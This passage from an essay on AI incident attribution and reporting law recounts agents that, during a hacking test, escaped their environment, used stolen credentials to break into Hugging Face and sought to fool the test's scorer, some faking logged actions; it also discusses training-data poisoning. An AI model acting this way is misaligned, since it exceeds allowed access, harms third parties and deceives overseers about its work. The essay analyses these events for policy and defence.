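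Hugging Face had a detailed record of the intrusion but couldn't connect it to an operator. OpenAI, which ran the models, needed Hugging Face's evidence to recognise what they had done. Earlier, on 27 June, its staff had followed an alert and found misbehaviour in the same kind of test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

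SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to be sceptical of OpenAI's account, because a story about a dangerously capable model also advertises it. This is a good reason to question how OpenAI described its models' abilities, but a weaker reason to doubt that OpenAI was responsible, because Hugging Face had its own matching evidence.

### Corrections after the name was known

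Identifying OpenAI settled one question, but the answers to several others kept changing:

| Question | 16 July | 21 July | End of August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which machine? | Many temporary ones, plus public services | OpenAI's test systems | Also a server that an unknown third party had set up |
| Which model? | Unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model | Mainly an internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol |
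| Which operator? | Unknown | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Why did the agents do it? | Unknown | To get the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |

The machines caused the most confusion. The agents had worked from a server outside both companies, on the cloud platform Modal. In late July, Reuters reported Modal as saying that the agent had accessed its systems. Hugging Face then clarified that Modal's platform was not compromised and that a Modal customer had left a program open to the public (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

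Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists further corrections from 30 July. The researchers who maintain ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was using, had no part in running OpenAI's test. Someone unknown had set up the program on Modal and labelled it CyberGym, the name of another benchmark, but the program had an opening that the original CyberGym software lacks. An investigator who traced the attack only as far as the machine, or trusted its label, could have accused Modal, its customer or the makers of CyberGym, none of whom ran the attack.

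OpenAI also reported that its models had used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data. Anyone who saw only the network traffic might have suspected the accounts' owners.

Even OpenAI's description of its own models changed. It first called the second one a "pre-release model", then said a week later that it was a research prototype the company had never planned to release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told Forlini that the company had named only two of the models in the combination, which left open whether there were more. The August report describes two and attributes most of the work to the prototype.

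### What the agents were trying to do

On 27 July, Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a technical timeline that Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. While stopping the intrusion, the company had recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside server. It matched these with its own logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July. This was a useful precaution because an intruder can alter any log it controls.

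From these actions, Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the benchmark's solutions. This fitted the evidence well, since the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to such benchmarks. OpenAI had given the same explanation on 21 July, saying that "all evidence" pointed to a narrow focus on solving the test.

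A month later, an outside review reached a different conclusion. Two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents could produce the answers before they attacked Hugging Face. The agents wrongly believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained the answers, and seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the program worked so that they could fool it.

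Both explanations predict much the same actions, such as searching for files about the benchmark, so Hugging Face's logs were poor evidence for choosing between them. The agents' written reasoning was much better, though imperfect, evidence, and investigators of human attackers rarely have anything like it. In about 7% of the records that METR checked, an agent had faked some of its apparent actions, although only on a small scale. The reviewers also relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and a small share of the agents' activity was missing from their data.

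### Whose intent counts

The agents' aims don't establish what OpenAI intended. The company says the models' actions were unintended, and METR's review supports this to some extent, since it found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. But METR did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or check the claims in its report. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI hasn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents. Those instructions would be some of the best evidence of what its staff asked for.

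It is hard to say whether this intrusion was an attack, if an attack has to be deliberate. Hugging Face found evidence of stolen credentials and a long series of actions aimed at getting further into its systems. A hardware fault or an ordinary bug would almost never produce that pattern, but there is no public evidence that any person wanted the intrusion. When software can choose its own steps, even clear signs of purpose in the logs don't show that a person had that purpose.

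Security expert Bruce Schneier asked why US prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. He also suggested that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis. The technical evidence would be identical either way, which supports Rid and Buchanan's view that attribution at the strategic level depends heavily on politics.

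Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how, in September 2026, researchers outside both companies found a large collection of material the agents had left on public websites. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own evidence, but it hadn't known about this collection, which had been public for more than two months. The find independently supports the technical account, but it doesn't provide a similar check on what OpenAI's staff knew or intended.

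### When the suspect is a customer

A defender has more evidence when the suspect is an employee, as at ByteDance, or someone who opened customer accounts to carry out the attack. In 2026, US laboratories accused named companies of extracting their models' abilities through mass querying. These queries have to go through accounts with the model's provider, so the provider can examine sign-up details, payments, network addresses and the queries themselves. Hugging Face's account records would have been less help, even though OpenAI was a customer, because the agents had used credentials belonging to other users.

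Such records are most useful for linking accounts. If a thousand accounts opened in the same week, shared a few payment cards and sent variations of the same questions, one organisation probably controlled them. It is harder to show which organisation, because the accounts might belong to a reseller, such as a shadow API. A payment or login traced to a company's staff would be stronger evidence, but an employee might have acted without the company's knowledge.

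The provider also has to show what the customer did with the answers. A company might send millions of queries to train a rival model, to compare products or to run a service of its own. The content of the queries can help show which, for example if the customer works systematically through one skill and always asks for the full reasoning. Similar answers from the rival's model are weaker evidence, because both models may have learned from the same public text.

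Outsiders usually can't check a provider's claim about who attacked its system. The provider has good reasons not to publish its customers' data or its detection methods, but nobody else can test the accusation or a denial without that information. Outsiders therefore have to judge the provider's stated confidence by its reputation for careful investigation, and the provider may have a commercial interest in the result.

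A provider could plant markers that outsiders can check. Suppose it picks 20 harmless questions with no correct answer, such as which of ten made-up names suits an imaginary town. It chooses one answer to each at random, gives those answers only to the suspicious accounts, and deposits a sealed copy of the list with an independent party. The probability that the rival's model would later match at least 12 of the 20 answers by luck is about one in 17 million.

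Anyone with access to the rival's model could repeat that test. A positive result would be strong evidence that the model's training data included the provider's answers, but not that the rival had sent the queries. A reseller could have kept the answers and sold them, or somebody could have posted them online.

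## What can be reported and repaired before the cause is known?

A company can usually report an incident, and stop most of the harm, long before it knows whether somebody attacked it. Some reporting laws allow for this, but others depend on facts that only an investigation can establish, so a company may not know whether it has to report until the deadline has passed. A company can switch off a suspect model at once, but it can't decide which training data to delete without some idea of what went wrong.

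### What the rules require

These are the main reporting rules in the European Union and the United States as of December 2026, including some that have not yet taken effect:

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Evidence of cause | Incomplete first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | A causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one | Allowed |
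| EU code of practice | A serious incident with one of the most capable general-purpose models | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | Reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm | Allowed, with the gaps noted |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" with a frontier model | 15 days | Facts that fit one of four legal categories | A short statement is enough |
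| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | The same | The same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | 72 hours | A reasonable belief that such an incident occurred | The same |
| US, CIRCIA | A substantial cyber incident at a critical-infrastructure company | 72 hours | A reasonable belief that the incident occurred | Allowed, with later updates |

Illinois also requires a developer to alert the police or another safety authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

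Of the three state laws, only California's is in force. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's law starts on 1 January 2027. The reporting duties in Illinois start the same day. CIRCIA, a 2022 federal law on critical infrastructure, left the details to the cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA proposed a rule in 2024, but companies have no duty to report until a final version takes effect.

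Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and in July the EU postponed the rules that define them. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), those rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Article 73 will therefore probably have little practical effect for at least another year.

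The code of practice is voluntary. Developers of general-purpose models can follow it to meet a reporting duty under the AI Act, and those that don't must show that they comply by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for these models in August 2026.

The bank's fraud filter falls outside Article 73 because the Act classes credit scoring as high-risk but exempts fraud detection. A model that scores loan applicants would be covered. But banks already have to report major computer incidents under a separate EU law, so under Article 73 the bank would only have to report violations of fundamental rights, for example if the model rejected applicants because of where they live.

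### What made the system fail, and what the system did

Article 73 requires evidence that the AI system caused the harm, but the provider doesn't have to know what made the system fail. Poisoned data, drift and a failing chip could all lead to the same report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. The link can be indirect, as when a scoring system wrongly rates someone as unreliable and a lender then refuses the loan. The Commission's examples of malfunctions include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy, which a provider can measure without knowing why they happened.

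The Act leaves unclear when the reporting deadline starts. A provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. But an event is a serious incident only if the system directly or indirectly led to the harm, so a provider could argue that the 15 days don't start until it knows about that link. The Act is stricter about deaths, which a provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was a cause.

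The draft guidance also excludes incidents that result from unexpected use or unexpected user errors, but it covers misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. A regulator might consider prompt injection foreseeable by now, but a provider could call a new version of it unexpected. The provider may need to know which kind of attack occurred before it can tell whether it has to report.

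Disruption of critical infrastructure is reportable only if it is irreversible, and it may be impossible to tell within the two days allowed. The Commission says the provider should send an initial report anyway. That seems a good way to handle most open questions about cause as well.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) separates reporting an incident from diagnosing it more clearly. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the model, the known chain of events and the response, to the best of the developer's knowledge, and the root cause can come later. Developers note what they don't yet know, send updates at least every four weeks, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

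Even so, the code's deadlines run from the day a developer learns that its own model was involved, which is a step towards attribution. Hugging Face knew by 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion to its own models until 20 July. If the code covered this incident, OpenAI had until 25 July to report it. A developer with worse monitoring might have made the connection much later, which would have pushed back its deadline.

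CIRCIA covers events that endanger information or computer systems "without lawful authority", so a power company whose control system fails because of a worn chip presumably has nothing to report. If a rowhammer attack did the same damage, the company might have to report it. But the company may be unable to tell the two apart within the statute's 72-hour reporting window.

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, handles this better. It defines an incident by its effect on data and services, whatever the cause, and requires an early warning within 24 hours. In that warning, the company indicates whether it suspects a malicious act, but it must report the incident either way.

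### Did the state laws cover the Hugging Face intrusion?

The three state laws define a critical safety incident the same way, with four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm: an injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, an injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Nobody reported harm of this kind from the Hugging Face intrusion.

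The remaining category concerns deception. It applies if a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the intrusion may not meet all of these conditions:

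- **Deception.** The agents escaped their test environment and tried to complete the test with stolen information. That may be deception, but they may also have simply used every available means, and public reports in July didn't show whether they had tried to hide it.
- **The test.** OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment. It apparently didn't design the test to provoke deception or an attack on a real company, so this condition is arguably met.
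- **Catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest condition to satisfy. The financial harm was limited, nobody was hurt, and most improvements in a model's abilities increase its potential for harm to some extent.

The case for deception became stronger in late August, when METR's reviewers concluded that the agents had probably intended to fool the program that scored the test. But California's 15 days, counted from 20 July, had ended on 4 August, so OpenAI would have missed the deadline if it had waited for that evidence before deciding whether the law applied. The conclusion about catastrophic risk is still open to dispute, so Arnold and Llerena seem right that the law's coverage is uncertain.

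OpenAI disclosed the intrusion publicly the day after it made the connection, so the uncertainty did little damage this time. A less forthcoming company could have used the same doubts as a reason to stay silent. Even a mandatory report might have added little. According to IRMI, New York requires such a report to include the date, a short plain statement, whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and the reasons the incident qualifies. To give those reasons, the developer has to classify the incident, but it doesn't have to include details that would help others judge it, such as how hard the test environment was to escape.

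Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an incident is unexpected, shows advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as hacking, or exposes a failure of safety or security. They would keep deception and loss of control as sufficient but not necessary reasons to report. They also want regulators to have the power to ask follow-up questions.

New York and Illinois plan to accept reports from the public as well as from developers. A victim such as Hugging Face could then report what it saw without knowing whose model was responsible.

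### The case for narrow triggers

Broad reporting rules take time from both companies and the regulator. The engineers who understand an incident may have to describe it to the regulator while they are still trying to stop it. In the earlier example, a company sees 50 faults for every act of sabotage. If companies had to report all of these incidents, the regulator would receive 5,100 reports to learn about 100 attacks. At ten hours to write each report and two to read it, companies would spend 51,000 hours writing and the regulator would spend 10,200 hours reading, or about a year's work for six full-time readers.

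The Commission reads part of Article 73 narrowly for a similar reason. It wants providers to report only significant, large-scale violations of fundamental rights, because otherwise authorities would receive many reports that need no action.

Asking for evidence would help the agency find the likelier cases of sabotage without requiring the company to decide whether sabotage had occurred. If each report had to state whether the company had found a login it couldn't explain, then on the earlier figures, companies would answer yes in 160 of the 5,100 reports, and 60 of those would involve sabotage. The agency could read those 160 first. It couldn't ignore the other 4,940, because they would still include 40 acts of sabotage.

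Confidentiality is a stronger objection. A report may contain trade secrets, customers' data or details of an unfixed weakness, and a leaked report could help the next attacker. Companies may also investigate less thoroughly if every discovery creates a duty to report. Arnold and Llerena accept much of this. They propose clear confidentiality rules, regular reports that combine and anonymise less urgent incidents, and brief notices during emergencies, with details to follow. They would require short reports for a broad range of incidents and reserve more demanding reports for a narrower range.

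A brief notice seems the best compromise, though a company's lawyers will want to check any statement that a customer could later use in court. They should find it easier to approve a notice that describes what happened than one that names the cause.

### What security teams need to know

A short report of harm is enough to alert a regulator, but other companies may not learn from it whether they are at risk. Bieringer and colleagues argue that the OECD's reporting format, which has no fields about an attacker, covers only one part of ordinary security reporting, the scoring of an incident's impact. The format doesn't record what weakness the attacker exploited or what skills the attack required.

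The OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents*, a blog post by some of the same researchers, uses the example of a security camera to illustrate the problem. If the camera's software fails to recognise people with certain facial features, a report needs to describe who was harmed and how. If burglars alter their faces so the camera doesn't recognise them, other owners also need to know how easy the trick is, how many people know it and which other products use the same software.

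These facts affect who should receive the report. If attackers already know about a weakness, a public warning helps everyone else. If hardly anyone knows, it is usually better to tell only the companies that can fix it. An agency that treats the incident as an ordinary malfunction might publish the details too early.

Most security questions make no sense for, say, an accident with a robot, so adding them to every report isn't a good solution either. The blog post suggests extra fields that apply only to security incidents, and a clear way to move a case from safety staff to security staff when nobody is sure whether it reveals a vulnerability. That would help with cases whose cause is unknown, provided the safety staff know what to look for.

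Even a full security report on an AI system may be hard for other companies to use, because the owner usually keeps the data and model secret. With an ordinary program, they can often inspect the flawed part. Bieringer and colleagues propose an independent body to oversee reporting and advise the companies affected. The body would need access to the confidential material to check reports properly, and companies may resist giving it.

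### Why nobody can count the attacks

Existing databases don't show how common attacks are. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections in June 2025, including these six:

| Collection | Entries | Coverage | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | More than 4,500 | Security and other incidents | News and research papers |
| AIRD | More than 2,000 | AI security | Users' submissions |
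| huntr | More than 1,500 | Security flaws | Users' submissions |
| AI Incident Database | More than 1,000 | Mostly incidents unrelated to security | News and research papers |
| Grosse and colleagues | 32 | Security and other incidents | Anonymous reports |
| MITRE case studies | 31 | Security and other incidents | News and research papers |

The largest collection has about 145 times as many entries as the smallest because they collect different things. A news story about a chatbot's bad advice and a software flaw that a researcher found for a reward each count as one entry, though either may not involve an attack. The same event can appear in several collections, so adding the totals would count it more than once.

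The collections also miss many attacks. Journalists can't report an attack that the victim kept secret or never noticed. Companies may be more willing to report an attack anonymously, but only one of the nine collections used anonymous reports, and it had 32 entries.

The newer catalogue by Wang and colleagues is no better for this purpose, because researchers staged many of its attacks. The number of known incidents will probably rise when the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January, even if the actual number stays the same.

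### Repairs that don't need a diagnosis

Some repairs are worth making whatever the cause:

- **Withdrawing the model.** The bank can send payments to human reviewers or an older set of rules. This stops the model from doing further harm, but reviewing every payment by hand would be slow and expensive.
- **Changing passwords and keys.** This locks out anyone who stole the old ones and does little harm if nobody did. Hugging Face did this before it knew who was behind the intrusion.
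- **Replacing a suspect device.** A new graphics card solves the problem if the old one was failing. It also gets rid of damage from a rowhammer attack, though the attacker may be able to reach the new card too.
- **Restoring a checkpoint.** An older copy of the model removes any later change to the weights, whether a fault or an attacker made it.

Each of these repairs can also destroy evidence. Before making one, the bank should copy the weights in memory, the file on disk, the training data and the logs, and keep the old card. Copying a large model may take a while, so if people are in danger, the bank should first take the model out of service and leave the machine running.

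For systems under Article 73, preserving evidence is partly a legal duty. After reporting a serious incident, a provider must inform the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft guidance counts software updates, hardware replacements, overwritten training data and changed logs as possible alterations. The Act doesn't require the provider to wait for permission, so it can notify the authorities and make an urgent repair the same day.

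Other decisions require a diagnosis. To delete poisoned data, the bank has to know which records are bad. If it deletes too few, the poison stays in the training set, but if it deletes everything from the past year, the filter may no longer recognise new kinds of fraud. Some methods can make a backdoor harmless without finding it, but they work only for models much simpler than modern language models.

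The bank also has to decide how far back to restore. Suppose it saves a checkpoint every week and last examined the model thoroughly ten weeks ago. The ten-week-old copy is the safest choice, but it wasn't trained on any of the frauds since then. Last week's copy was trained on nearly all of them, but it also contains any damage more than a week old. Without knowing when the damage began, the bank can't tell how much it gains by going back further. Even the ten-week-old copy could contain a backdoor that the examination missed.

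### When the wrong diagnosis brings the problem back

Suppose the fraud filter retrains at the end of every week on the latest four weeks of payments. An intruder steals a data supplier's password and starts relabeling frauds as honest payments. Assume that each poisoned week in the training data adds one percentage point to the share of frauds the filter misses, and that the bank learns immediately which payments were fraudulent. After four weeks, the share of missed frauds has risen from 2% to 6%.

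Engineers find memory errors on one of the training server's graphics cards. The card really is failing, so they blame it for the missed frauds, replace it and restore the checkpoint from before the trouble began. The filter goes back to missing 2% of frauds, which seems to confirm the diagnosis.

But restoring the old checkpoint would have produced the same recovery whatever had damaged the weights, because that checkpoint predates the poisoning. At the end of week 5, the filter retrains on data from weeks 2 to 5. All four weeks are poisoned, so this single retraining returns the share of missed frauds to 6%, a level the original attack took four weeks to reach.

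The table compares four responses at the end of week 4:

| Diagnosis | Repair | Missed frauds after week 5 | After week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing card | Replace the card and restore the checkpoint | 6% | 6% |
| Poisoning since week 3 | Remove the supplier's data from weeks 3 and 4, change the password | 3% | 2% |
| Poisoning since week 1 | Remove all the supplier's data so far, keep the password | 3% | 4% |
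| Poisoning since week 1 | Remove all the supplier's data so far, change the password | 2% | 2% |

A wrong start date does limited damage here, because the remaining poisoned week soon drops out of the training data. The damage would be greater if the filter trained on a full year of payments. Leaving the password unchanged is worse, because every week adds new poisoned data.

The true outcomes arrive about a month late, so for weeks after the problem returned, the bank could still believe that the new card had fixed it. Calling a random sample of cardholders, as in the earlier test for false labels, would show much sooner that the supplier's labels were wrong.

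The bank has a safer response that doesn't depend on the diagnosis. It can restore the old checkpoint, stop the weekly retraining, change every supplier's password and set aside all the data from the past month. In the example, this would keep the share of missed frauds at 2% while the bank investigated. It would work less well if fraudsters had changed their methods, because the old model would miss the new frauds and couldn't learn from them. The bank would then need to add human review until it had data it could trust.

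The same mistake could end up in an official report. Under the EU code of practice, an incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the risk. A developer that replaced a failing card could reasonably believe it had done this, and could name the card as the root cause in its final report while the poisoned data was still in use. It should therefore wait for the model to retrain, and check the result against trusted labels, before it declares the incident resolved.
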